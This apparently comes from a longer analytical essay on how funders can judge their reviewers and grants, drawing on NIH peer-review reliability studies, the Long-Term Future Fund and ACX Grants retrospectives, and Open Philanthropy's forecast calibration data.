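Open Philanthropy had a handful of reviews of MIRI's work and no later outcome to check them against. Biomedicine offers a much better test of expert opinion. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has scored grant applications for decades, and researchers can link its grants to the papers, citations and patents that followed. They can therefore check whether reviewers agree with each other and whether the projects reviewers prefer turn out better.

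Most of the evidence concerns the R01, NIH's main grant for a single research project. Up to three scientists read and score each application. NIH drops nearly half the applications at that point, and a panel of scientists called a study section discusses and scores the rest. NIH converts the scores to percentiles, where 0 is the best, and funds applications roughly in that order until the money runs out.

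### How far reviewers agree

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, re-created this process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications and found no agreement about which applications were better. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), the university's account of the study, reports that each reviewer was consistent in turning strengths and weaknesses into a score, but their methods differed so much that the same number of weaknesses could earn quite different scores.

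The usual measure of agreement is reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications rather than from differences between reviewers or chance. For these 25 applications, the estimated reliability was zero, and the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval was 0.14.

All 25 applications were good, though, and NIH had funded them all, some at the first attempt and the others after revision. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, looked at 2,076 real R01 applications of every quality. The reliability was 0.34 for a single reviewer and a respectable 0.61 for an average of three. When they kept only the better-scored applications, the estimated reliability fell, reaching zero once they had removed about the bottom third. Reliability depends on how large the differences between applications are relative to the noise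 in the scores, and removing the weak applications shrinks the differences but leaves most of the noise.

This demonstration somewhat exaggerates the problem, because Erosheva and colleagues ranked the applications by the same scores whose agreement they then measured. Pier and colleagues used fresh reviewers. For a rough calculation of what to expect in that case, suppose that quality and reviewers' errors are both normally distributed, that a single reviewer has a reliability of 0.34 over the full range, and that NIH funds the best 18% of applications. Among the funded applications, a fresh reviewer would have a reliability of about 0.21 if NIH had chosen them by the average of three reviewers' scores, and about 0.10 if it had chosen them without error. An estimate of zero is therefore low even for this narrow range, but with only 25 applications it could easily be off by that much.

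*How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) gives a more precise figure from a larger experiment, in which 412 scientists reviewed 48 R01 proposals, with about 26 reviewers for each. NIH had funded half of the proposals as submitted and initially turned down the other half. Three reviewers together had a reliability of 0.2, which implies about 0.08 for one. The reviewers worked alone, without the discussion that follows at NIH. Reviewers' agreement about fairly good proposals thus seems to be very low but not zero.

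Reviewers agree more often about which applications are bad than about which are good. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best. The cut-off explains part of this gap. Scores ran from 1 (best) to 5, and only scores below 2 counted as fundable, so two reviewers who gave a weak application a 3 and a 4 still agreed that it should not be funded. Pairs with more expertise did not agree more often.

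The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), found similar results. It collected 134,991 reviews from three Norwegian medical charities and Norway's national research council. The team preregistered its predictions and methods. The reliability of a single reviewer ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, close to the values of around 0.2 that *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* reports from several earlier studies, with one exception at 0.80.

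Specialists in an application's subject disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, although Hesselberg and colleagues had expected them to agree more. Perhaps the specialists noticed more problems on which informed people differ, or funders sent them the harder cases. Correcting every reviewer's scores for general harshness or leniency would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers judged particular applications, so training reviewers or replacing the strict ones would probably not help much.

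### Whether better scores lead to better results

Reviewers could disagree widely and still, on average, favour better work. The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested this in 2015 with 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded from 1980 to 2008. For each grant, they counted the papers that acknowledged it within five years, the citations to those papers up to 2013, and the patents that drew on the work. They compared grants scored by the same study section in the same year. They also adjusted for the applicant's earlier papers and grants, experience and institution, so that reviewers would get no credit for recognising a successful scientist.

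A score about 10 percentile points worse was associated with 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents. The gap was widest for the most successful papers, as grants with the worse score produced 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1% of their year. This is some evidence against the common complaint that reviewers favor safe projects over potentially important ones, at least among funded projects. The scores did not help identify grants that would produce papers hardly anyone cited.

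Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that group, the score accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations. When one grant was drawn at random from the more-cited half and another from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant had the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Only grants with a percentile of 2 or better clearly stood out from the rest, and even among those with a perfect 0, 17% had produced no citations.

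Both analyses can be right because the number of citations varies widely from grant to grant. The average grant in the full data led to 291 citations, the median grant to 116, and the standard deviation was 574. In the sample that Fang and colleagues used, a difference of ten percentile points corresponded to about 96 citations, which is a third of the average but only a sixth of the standard deviation. A difference of this size is quite useful to an agency that funds thousands of projects, but it gives almost no help in predicting whether one particular project will succeed.

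Fang and colleagues could not adjust for the year of each grant. They noted that citations per paper had roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while NIH was becoming more selective, so even the weak correlation they found may partly reflect when the grants were awarded. Li and Agha did adjust for year and still found a relationship.

The usefulness of a weak score depends on the decision. Fang and colleagues report an average percentile of 9.2 for the more-cited half of grants and 9.9 for the less-cited half, with a spread of about 5.6 in each. If a better-than-median score counts as a positive result, this is roughly a 53/47 signal. In the earlier worked example, even a 55/45 signal was useless for deciding whether to expand a programme. But NIH has a fixed budget and must choose between applications that look about equally good, so a signal only slightly better than a coin toss can still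 help it rank them.

The findings of Pier and colleagues are also consistent with this. Li and Agha had more than 5,000 times as many applications and used the final scores of whole panels. A relationship they could easily measure would be undetectable among 25 applications.

These results don't show how well reviewers recognise projects that NIH should reject. A rejected project has no NIH-supported papers to count, and the applicant's other work isn't a fair comparison, because the grant itself helps people to publish. The few badly scored projects that NIH funds are also unusual. About 1% of the grants in the 2015 study had a percentile worse than 50, and in that group worse scores went with more citations. NIH staff had presumably seen something in those applications that the panels missed. A funder that checks its reviewers only against the grants it made will include such exceptions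 and may underrate the reviewers.

Citations also come from the same scientific community as the reviews. If biomedical scientists overrate a fashionable method, they will give good scores to proposals that use it and later cite the resulting papers. The scores will then predict citations but may not predict anything about health.

### What more reviewers can and cannot fix

When reviewers' errors are independent, asking more of them works well. An average keeps the differences between applications, while the reviewers' separate errors partly cancel. With k reviewers, the variance of the error falls to 1/k of what it was for one. If a single reviewer has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average:

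reliability of k reviewers = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

When r is 0.2, three reviewers together have a reliability of 0.6/1.4, or 0.43. Ten have 2.0/2.8, or 0.71, and twelve reach 0.75, which many researchers treat as the threshold for good reliability. Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that the four funders they studied, which used three to five reviewers per application, would need between 8 and 14 to reach that threshold. Forscher and colleagues estimated that even a reliability of 0.5 would take twelve reviewers for the better NIH proposals, which differ less from one another.

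Errors that reviewers share, for instance because they trained in the same tradition, do not cancel when scores are averaged. If any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of c, k reviewers are only as informative as k / (1 + (k − 1) × c) independent ones. With c at 0.5, ten reviewers are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent reviewers, and a hundred are equivalent to just under two.

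A funder would have trouble noticing this, because a mistake that reviewers share about an application looks the same in their scores as a real difference in quality. Suppose quality accounts for 20% of the variation in single scores, shared errors for 40%, and separate errors for 40%. Two reviewers' errors about the same application would then have a correlation of 0.5.

| Reviewers | Worth how many independent reviewers | Reliability the funder would measure | Share of variation in the average due to quality |
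|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 20% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 27% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 0.94 | 31% |
| Unlimited | 2 | 1.00 | 33% |

With ten reviewers, measured reliability would be excellent, yet more than two-thirds of the variation in the average score would be unrelated to quality. If all the errors were independent, measured reliability with ten reviewers would be lower, at 0.71, but quality would account for 71% of the variation in the average score.

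Low agreement is slightly reassuring in this respect, because reviewers who agree very little cannot have large errors in common. Anything they share, right or wrong, makes their scores more alike. The correlation between their errors therefore cannot exceed the single-reviewer reliability, whether that is 0.34 or 0.08. A correlation of 0.5 is too high for NIH reviewers working separately, but more plausible for people who have talked to each other first.

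*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measured how discussion affects agreement between reviewers, using a statistic on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Before the panels met, agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion it rose to 0.67 within panels, but between panels judging the same applications it was −0.05. The members of each panel had persuaded one another, but different panels had reached different conclusions, which a funder with a single panel would not have seen.

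Reviewers can also agree because they all use the same shortcut. Forscher and colleagues found that reviewers agreed most about the investigator's quality, and suspected that they were counting past papers and grants. Reviewers who do this will reach similar ratings whether or not the counts are a good guide to the proposed research. They agreed much less about a proposal's significance, and it would take 17 to 21 reviewers to rate it with a reliability of 0.5. For an exploratory grant, significance is usually what the funder most wants to know.

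### Early citations and novel research

A funder can wait a few years and count citations instead of asking reviewers. Citations reflect the choices of many scientists, including people who never saw the proposal. But novel papers tend to be cited more slowly than others.

*Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) used reference lists to measure the novelty of 1,056,936 research articles from 2001, in all disciplines, and tracked the citations to each. A paper counted as novel if it cited a combination of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and as more novel the harder the combination was to make. Citations to highly novel papers varied more than citations to other papers. Highly novel papers were more likely to be among the most cited in the long run, but less likely to be over a short period. Novel papers also tended to appear in journals with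 a lower impact factor (average citations per paper) than expected.

A new combination of journals is a crude indicator of a new idea, since some such combinations are trivial and a radical paper may cite only familiar journals. The study also measures outcomes by citations, so it can show that early counts predict later counts poorly, but not that the most cited papers did the most good. Within those limits, the finding is bad news for funders who want quick feedback, because exploratory grants are meant to support this kind of work.

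Biologists recognised the importance of Gregor Mendel's pea experiments only in 1900, 34 years after he published them. No funder could plan around a wait that long, and most neglected papers deserve neglect. But even a delay of several years is enough for a funder to learn the wrong lesson from a grant.

Suppose a funder supports 1,000 novel projects and 1,000 conventional ones, and 10% of the novel projects and 5% of the conventional ones eventually produce a major result. After three years, only a fifth of the novel successes can be identified from citations, compared with four-fifths of the conventional ones. The funder therefore counts 20 novel successes and 40 conventional ones, and concludes that conventional projects succeed twice as often, when in fact they succeed half as often. More three-year data would only make the funder more confident in the wrong conclusion. If it then stops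 funding novel projects, it will have few late successes of its own from which to learn of its mistake.

The funder could avoid the error by allowing for the delay. A conventional project with no sign of success after three years has probably failed, since its chance of a major result has fallen from 5% to about 1%. For a novel project, the same lack of early success lowers the chance only from 10% to about 8%, which would rarely justify a different decision. The funder should therefore give very little weight to early citations when judging novel work. This requires knowing roughly how slow recognition is in its field. The funder must also decide which projects are novel before it sees the results, because otherwise it could excuse any disappointing project as ahead of its time.

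Early citation counts and journal prestige both undervalue novel papers, so checking one against the other may not reveal the bias. Reviewers from the same tradition can likewise agree because they share a bias. Wang and colleagues warned that growing use of citation measures could turn funding decisions against novelty. A funder can also delay its judgement, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does by supporting scientists over long periods, but it then has to make its next grants before it knows how the earlier ones turned out.

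### A field with few qualified reviewers

Adding reviewers is the simplest way to make reviews less noisy, but a small field usually can't do it. If only about 20 people have the right background, as may have been true of MIRI's most admired 2016 paper, having 8 to 14 of them review each proposal would take up much of the field's time, and several would have to judge their own colleagues.

They would also have more in common than NIH's reviewers. People in a small field often share teachers, employers and funders, and many of them discuss the important proposals before anyone asks for a formal opinion. Nobody has measured the correlation between their errors, but it could well be higher than in biomedicine. If it is 0.5, the average score from two independent reviewers would be slightly more accurate than the average from ten insiders. Outsiders know less about the subject and will make larger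 errors, but three independent outsiders would match the ten insiders even if the variance of each outsider's error was 65% larger. A funder in this position should care more about where its reviewers come from than about how many it has, and should collect their scores before they talk to each other.

A small pool of reviewers can also distort comparisons. At the Kavli Trust, the smallest of the four Norwegian funders, twelve reviewers handled nearly 300 applications, and their scores differed from each application's mean by almost twice as much, on average, as at the other funders. Hesselberg and colleagues attributed this to the small pool. The trust's reliability was still typical, because its scores also varied more between applications. With so few reviewers, one or two unusual ones can determine what the funder believes about its whole process.

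Early citations are less useful in a small field than in biomedicine, because they come mostly from the same people who would have reviewed the paper, so a high count may only reflect the reviewers' opinion. Citations from a neighbouring field, or use of the work by someone with no stake in the original programme, would be better evidence, but usually take longer to appear.

Small funders also cannot check their reviewers as researchers have checked NIH's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a relationship as weak as the one Fang and colleagues found, at the usual 5% significance level, a funder would need scores and outcomes for about 1,000 grants. A funder with 50 grants could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.4 or more, several times stronger than the one at NIH. If it found no correlation, it could not tell whether its reviewers were useless or as good as NIH's.

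## What small funders found when they looked back: the Long-Term Future Fund and ACX Grants

A funder with a few dozen grants has too little data to test its reviewers statistically, but it can check what came of each grant. Two small funders that support AI safety research, among other things, have done this. The Long-Term Future Fund pooled donations, mostly from people in the effective altruism movement, and specialised in small grants to individuals and new projects. The writer Scott Alexander runs ACX Grants through his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

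### The Long-Term Future Fund's 2018–2019 grants

In 2021 Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* reviewed the outcomes of grants from two of the fund's early rounds. The grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere searched briefly for each one on Google and on two internet forums that many of them used, and he followed up on a few directly. He kept the work short, hoping to get most of the value of a full evaluation for a fraction of the effort. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest, and rated the other 23.

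| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 (26%) | $178,500 (22%) |
| About as expected | 5 (22%) | $147,250 (18%) |
| Somewhat disappointing | 3 (13%) | $80,000 (10%) |
| Unsuccessful | 3 (13%) | $110,000 (13%) |
| Unclear (very little information) | 6 (26%) | $287,900 (36%) |
| All rated grants | 23 | $803,650 |

Between 11 and 17 of the 23 grants (48% to 74%) did at least as well as expected, depending on how many of the six in the "very little information" row fell short. The range is wider when measured in money, from 41% to 76%, because those six grants averaged about $48,000, against $30,000 for the rest. Including the five grants that Sempere left out would widen the range by number of grants to 39% to 79%.

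Sempere himself put the success rate at 30 to 40%, which is lower than the table gives even if all six of those grants fell short. He was partly disappointed, though he thought it might mean that the fund was taking about the right amount of risk. The table doesn't show whether that is so, because it counts successes without measuring their size. A hits-based funder could do very well with a success rate of 10% or badly with one of 74%. It is also unclear what "as expected" means for a long shot, since a grant with a one-in-ten chance of success will most likely fail.

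Sempere at first took a lack of public output as a sign that a project had failed. He changed his mind after following up on some of the grants and finding work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to interpret. A lack of public output is still some evidence of failure, since people usually announce good news. If grants that fell short were twice as likely as the others to leave little trace, Sempere's counts would imply that about 37% of the disappointing grants and 18% of the rest did so. Two or three of the six grants that left little trace would then have done at least as well as expected, as would 59% of all the grants. If both kinds of grant were equally likely to leave little trace, the overall share would be 65%. Emailing the six grantees might have shown which assumption is right, though more searching on Google probably would not have.

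He kept the individual ratings private, apart from two examples, and shared them with some of the fund's managers, a few of whom said they were at least somewhat useful. He expected some grantees to find public ratings unfair or stressful. Researchers who had produced nothing might feel worse after a bad public review, and other people might treat them poorly, even though most had probably taken a sensible risk that didn't work out. His ratings were also speculative, and a mistake could do a lot of harm to the grantee. These are good reasons, and a funder that wants people to attempt risky projects should be especially careful not to shame those who fail. But without the individual ratings, other funders can learn from the table roughly how the fund did, but not which kinds of project to avoid.

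One of the two published examples is a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, whose AI safety videos came up earlier. His videos averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the two years after it averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant "more successful than expected", though he too could not tell whether the videos had produced researchers, donors or wider change. The other example is a $50,000 grant to Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. According to its organiser, the grant kept Kocherga open until 2020, after which the centre supported itself and moved its events online. Sempere rated this grant "as successful as expected", but thought the case for Kocherga's impact had changed little in three years. The grant may have done a lot of good, but people learned little from it about whether such centres are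 worth funding.

The look-back suggested one usable lesson, that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to fare considerably better. This is plausible, but Sempere's method would exaggerate the difference. A brief search will find the results of someone with an established blog or video channel, while a newcomer who writes a good unpublished report may end up in the "very little information" row. A fund that acted on the lesson would also favour people who could afford to work unpaid first.

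### What growth did to the record

The fund soon became much larger. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal (2023), its departing chair, writes that it had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". In 2020 the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. In the year to March 2023 it received 878 and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. Its managers worked part-time, mostly for three to ten hours a week, and turnover was high. By default only one manager looked closely at an application, and a second person checked the decision.

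The fund used to publish detailed reports explaining its grants. Bergal stopped requiring them because evaluating applications was already overwhelming the managers, and the fund listed its grants in a database instead. She hoped managers would still write up grants on their own initiative, but later thought this was obviously not going to happen without her encouragement. She also stopped requiring every grantee to accept a public report. In the fund's payout report for January 2022 to April 2023, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues count 327 grants paid, of which 52, worth $1.41 million, went to people who asked not to appear in public reports. In *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations*, Zhang (2024) wrote up only a selection of the later grants, and 13 more grantees had asked for privacy.

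Bergal presents this as a choice between adding to what other people know about grantmaking and making more good grants. She had always believed more in the second, and she thought optional reporting had attracted better applications, though she acknowledged that others could reasonably disagree. Her position is consistent if the grants had high direct value. It is weaker for grants that the fund made partly for their information value, since that value shrinks when other funders can't see why the fund made the grant or how it turned out.

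Growth had also given the fund enough grants to learn from statistically. If experienced grantees succeed 60% of the time and newcomers 40%, a standard test on Sempere's 23 grants, split evenly between the two groups, would detect the difference only about 15% of the time. With 263 grants, it would do so about 90% of the time. Such a test needs an outcome for every grant, and a record of what the fund expected would make it far more useful. Grantees did send reports to the fund's parent organisation, and Sempere suggested using these reports to make evaluations more automatic. In a few minutes per grant, a manager could also have written one line giving the expected result and a probability that someone could later score. That would have preserved much of the learning value without the burden of writing essays for the public.

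### Evaluating the fund from outside

In 2023, Giving What We Can, which advises donors, examined the Long-Term Future Fund as part of a project to check charity evaluators and grantmakers. It spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation, much of it on planning and communication. Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) recommended the Long-Term Future Fund and gave it half the budget of a new fund for reducing catastrophic risks. The main reasons were that the Long-Term Future Fund had strong applicants, a good basic process for choosing between them and room for much more money, and that there was no clearly better alternative. None of these reasons concerned how its past grants had turned out. Giving What We Can also criticised the Long-Term Future Fund's slow responses and the "quantity, diversity, and quality of its recorded grant reasoning", and attributed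 both problems mainly to the difficulty of keeping up with applications.

In late 2025 Giving What We Can (2025) listed a re-evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund among its next priorities, but it never appeared, because the fund announced its closure in August 2026. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) reports that only one of the eight grantmakers and evaluators it approached that year was ready for an evaluation. The Long-Term Future Fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has agreed to be evaluated in early 2027. Giving What We Can does not think its 2023 findings can support a decision about the successor, which has a different team and a somewhat different scope.

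The fund's outgoing lead took a similar view in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* (2026). He wanted the new team to have a new name because he thought the old fund's track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. If he is right, much of what the fund learned will stay with those people. Some of them will keep making grants elsewhere and may use it there, and he will advise the new fund himself. Its new staff must otherwise rely on what their predecessors wrote down, so the missing reports limit what they can learn. The old fund made more than 820 grants in nine years, worth just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (Lundin, 2026), and Sempere's look-back covered fewer than 3% of them.

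Lundin, who leads the new fund and takes a hits-based approach, has promised quarterly public reports with aggregate figures on impact. The totals would include private grants without naming them. If private grants were left out, a fund's public record could look better or worse than its real one, depending on which grantees asked for privacy.

### Three million dollars of ACX Grants

Alexander's review is less systematic than Sempere's but much more open about individual projects. Astral Codex Ten's 2025 *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* covers 73 grants, worth about $3 million, from rounds that Alexander announced in late 2021 and early 2024. The projects ranged from drug development to voting reform, and most of the descriptions are in the grantees' own words.

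Missing information was about as common as in Sempere's sample. Alexander reports that he received no update that year on 17 of the 73 grants, partly because some of his requests had gone to spam folders. Here too, a missing update did not necessarily mean that a grant had failed. The Good Science Project, which campaigns to improve US government funding of science, sent nothing, yet Alexander counted it among his successes. He had also failed to notice that a project he funded to repeat new psychology studies had been running for years and had completed eleven replications. He missed this even though he had tried to follow the founder's work, so an outsider doing a quick search could easily have missed it too.

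Grantees' self-reports were also hard to interpret. In 2022, a year after the first round, Astral Codex Ten published grantees' ratings of their own progress on a scale of 1 to 10, where 5 meant "about as well as expected". The average was 6.5, and only five of the 33 public ratings were below 5. Alexander offered three possible explanations: applicants had underestimated their chances, they were now exaggerating their progress, or things had gone better than expected. He said he wasn't sure what he had learned from the updates, since most projects had nothing decisive to report yet.

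The later results allow a rough check of those ratings. Six grantees had rated themselves 6. By 2025 one of them had done the psychology replications, and another's advice to the government of Rwanda had contributed to the creation of 2,000 jobs. A third was running a journal that closed that year, and a fourth was working on open-source vaccines, a project Alexander thought had mostly fizzled out. Of two grantees who had rated themselves 10, one had a deworming drug in three mid-stage clinical trials, while the other had abandoned its software for testing trial designs and moved to AI safety. The only grantee to rate himself 1 later returned the money. So a very low rating may be informative, perhaps because people have little reason to invent one, but ratings of 6 and above don't seem to have distinguished the eventual successes from the rest.

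Alexander was most ambivalent about the science grants. Many scientists told him they had succeeded and could point to published papers, but he found it hard to judge whether anything useful had changed. His clearest example is a survey about human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The grantees did the survey as promised and published the results. Alexander liked the paper but found its effects "hard to measure." More time will make them easier to judge only if somebody can later trace a decision about such trials to the survey.

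Alexander lacked the expertise to judge other science grants. A company trying to make human eggs and sperm from other cells reported large increases in the activity of certain genes. The only evaluator he trusted to interpret this had recently started a competing company, so he could only hope the news was good. A bigger funder might have found another specialist, but there may be few people qualified to judge this work, as with MIRI's most technical paper.

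Alexander was more confident about projects that reached an interesting intermediate result and then stagnated. He wrote that in almost every case where he had feared this beforehand, he had been right and should have taken the fear more seriously. That would be a valuable lesson, because a funder can act on such a doubt before spending any money. But its value depends on how often the projects he had not doubted also stalled, which he doesn't report. If nine in ten of the doubted projects stalled, the doubt was a good warning if only three in ten of the others did, but almost useless if eight in ten did. He may also remember the doubts that came true better than those that didn't. And some projects that seem stalled may only be slow. For example, a gel for repairing the brain after strokes was still years from use in people, which he thought was about average for such a device.

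Alexander was most impressed by the lobbying and advocacy groups. He credited one of them, Good Ancestors, with persuading the Australian government to sign an international declaration on AI safety, among other things, and thought its work alone repaid a substantial part of the whole programme's cost. Another group had brought a bill before the US Congress that would give tax credits to people who donate a kidney to a stranger. But Alexander worried that lobbyists might be better than scientists at sounding successful, and that politicians like to make visitors feel heard whether or not they intend to do anything. Other grantmakers had told him about a lobbying group that looked excellent but might be doing net harm by drawing attention away from better ones.

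### Whether to prefer projects whose success is easy to show

A funder who took these results at face value would give more to lobbyists and less to scientists, even if the two kinds of grant were equally good. Suppose one in five of each truly succeeds. Lobbyists describe their work well, so 80% of their real successes look like successes, but so do 30% of their failures. Scientific results are harder to interpret, so only 30% of the real successes and 5% of the failures look successful. The funder would then see success in 40% of the lobbying grants and 10% of the science grants, and would conclude that lobbying works four times as well. But among the grants that looked successful, 60% of the science grants and 40% of the lobbying grants would be real successes.

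These percentages are invented, and lobbying may be the better investment. But the funder can't tell from the apparent success rates alone, and, as with early citations, more data of the same kind would not remove the bias. The funder needs to know how often each kind of project looks successful when it isn't. To find out, it could pay an independent specialist to investigate a few lobbying grants and a few science grants in depth, including some that looked like failures.

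Funders can learn from projects with observable results, which is one good reason to favour them. How much they learn depends on how visible failure would be. Lobbyists can report meetings and testimony even if no policy changes, though it will be clear whether the kidney bill passes. The online course on newborn care that ACX Grants supported in Nigeria is a better model. Its organisers counted more than 11,000 health workers who completed the course, but they also evaluated whether birth attendants gave better care afterwards, which could have shown no improvement.

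Alexander estimated the programme's overall value by extrapolating from the part he could measure, its start-ups. He valued the start-ups that came out of his grants at about $50 million, assumed that an early investor would own 5% of that, and got $2.5 million. About a fifth of the grants had gone to would-be start-ups, so if the charitable projects had done equally well, they would be worth about $10 million. He was unsure how well those harder-to-measure projects had done. He offered the estimate only as a sanity check, and noted that one successful company accounted for much of the total.

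Two of Alexander's other observations have a similar problem. He found that many of the best projects had succeeded quickly, and that people with conventional credentials usually did better than small, scrappy start-ups. A review after one to three years is bound to favour quick projects, just as early citation counts favour conventional ones. Well-credentialed people may do better work, but they are also more likely to find the money elsewhere, in which case the grant achieves less. Alexander raised this objection himself but did not resolve it. He also noticed that grants to good writers had tended to turn out well, but good writers also send better updates, which may make their projects look more successful than they are.

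Manifund, which helps to run ACX Grants, has similar difficulties with research on AI safety. It gives experts budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 to pass on to projects they choose. Richardson (2025), in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, reviewed three of these grants that he liked and three that he thought fitted the programme less well, and called the judgements "low-confidence". His favourites included $143,200 for the group that became Timaeus, which studies how abrupt changes during training shape the inside of a neural network. The grant was meant to test whether this was a promising approach to alignment. Richardson concluded that it was, citing the group's papers, a conference, talks at leading AI companies and a later $500,000 from another funder. However, he also wrote that he wasn't well placed to judge the idea's chances.

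These are signs that other people took the work seriously, but they are not fully independent of the grant. The leader of Timaeus was fairly sure that Manifund's public support had helped the group win its later funding. Manifund can reasonably count that help as a benefit of funding the group first, but it should then treat the later funding as weaker evidence that the research is good. The same problem applies to Alexander's first round. Several of his grantees soon received much larger sums from other funders, and he hoped his endorsement had helped.

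Richardson's less favourable judgements were mostly about whether Manifund was the right funder, not how the projects had turned out. One of the three projects, a website for essays on AI safety, had been public for only two weeks, so the expert who had funded it objected to its inclusion. Richardson also marked down a $200,000 grant for a new AI benchmark, partly because the details were confidential. Confidentiality is a fair objection for a programme whose grants are meant to inform other funders, but it doesn't show that the benchmark was a poor project.

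Alexander kept funding research alongside projects with visible results. According to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), he funded 42 of 654 applications in his next round. The grants included $94,000 more for the kidney campaign and $65,000 more for Good Ancestors, as well as research on asteroid detection, antibiotic resistance and producing drugs in yeast. In the review a few months earlier, a thinly traded prediction market had implied a 45% chance that the kidney bill would pass. By the time he renewed the grant, the markets implied a 25% chance that it would pass that year, though the campaign had gained 29 co-sponsors in Congress and Alexander remained optimistic about the following two years.

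## What funders predict and what they can later check: Open Philanthropy's grant forecasts

A funder that writes down what it expects from a grant can later check whether it was right. The Long-Term Future Fund mostly kept no such record, but Open Philanthropy did. When its staff write up a grant for approval, they can add predictions, each with a probability and a date. Once the date has passed, or when the grant comes up for renewal, someone, usually the person who made the prediction, marks it true, false or "not assessed".

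*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports the forecasting results for the whole organisation. Open Philanthropy made forecasts partly because it is hard to measure what grants achieve. It might never know whether a grant caused a grantee's success, but it could check whether the events it predicted had happened about as often as it expected.

By March 2022 the staff had made 2,850 predictions, about one for every $1 million they gave away. Of these, 1,345 had come due. Staff had marked 743 of them true or false and 115 "not assessed", and had not yet marked the other 487.

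### Calibration and resolution

Prieto measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)² across forecasts, where p is the probability the forecaster gave an event and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast has a squared error of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Perfect forecasts score 0, and forecasts that are always 50% score 0.25. Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217.

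This number combines two skills, and the score splits into parts that show them separately:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate the parts, one groups the forecasts by their stated probability. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the share for all events together. Uncertainty is b × (1 − b), where b is the share of all events that happened, so it equals 0.25 when b is one half.

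If half of 100 grants succeed, a forecaster who says 50% for every grant has perfect calibration, zero resolution and a Brier score of 0.25. A second forecaster gives 50 of the grants an 80% chance and the rest a 20% chance, and the grants succeed at those rates. Her calibration is also perfect, but her resolution is 0.3², or 0.09, so her score is 0.16. Only her forecasts could help a funder choose between the grants.

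For Open Philanthropy the sum was 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250 = 0.217. The staff were well calibrated but not very good at separating events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Prieto's counts, combined here into wider groups, show both.

| Stated probability | Predictions | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 86 | 17% |
| Over 20%, up to 40% | 133 | 33% |
| Over 40%, up to 60% | 251 | 53% |
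| Over 60%, up to 80% | 224 | 67% |
| Over 80% | 49 | 80% |

The main exception to the good calibration was among events that staff had rated more than 90% likely. Only five of the eight happened, though eight is too few to draw much of a conclusion from.

The forecasts' resolution of 0.037 is better than it sounds, because the maximum of 0.25 would require knowing every outcome in advance. Staff had rated 66% of the events that happened as more likely than not, compared with 33% of those that didn't. That is a likelihood ratio of about 2, which would have been enough to act on in the earlier worked example if the forecasts had been about the events that mattered. Untrained volunteers in their first year at the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, had a Brier score of 0.21, and the combined forecasts on the website Metaculus averaged 0.150. But those forecasters answered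 different questions and could update their answers. Prieto notes that Open Philanthropy's staff produced most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes. People can become well calibrated just by reflecting on how much they know, but improving resolution usually takes research into the particular case.

A funder whose forecasts have low resolution can still learn from its grants. A third of these forecasts were between 40% and 60%, so the staff were unsure of many outcomes and could learn from seeing them. But Prieto reported in *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, slides for a June 2022 workshop, that the forecasts did not seem to be getting more accurate over time. Harder questions could have hidden an improvement, though.

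### What the staff were predicting

Some of the published examples come fairly close to what the funder wanted to achieve. One was that a grantee would play a leading role in securing more than 20 new pledges to stop using caged hens, which would improve the lives of over 20 million birds. But many are about the grantee's organisation. Staff gave a 70% chance that one grantee would have employees in at least two European countries besides Britain by 2018, and a 60% chance that another would make certain hires within nine months. Prieto's slides include sample predictions that an academic research centre would hire two postdocs and publish three papers on population ethics.

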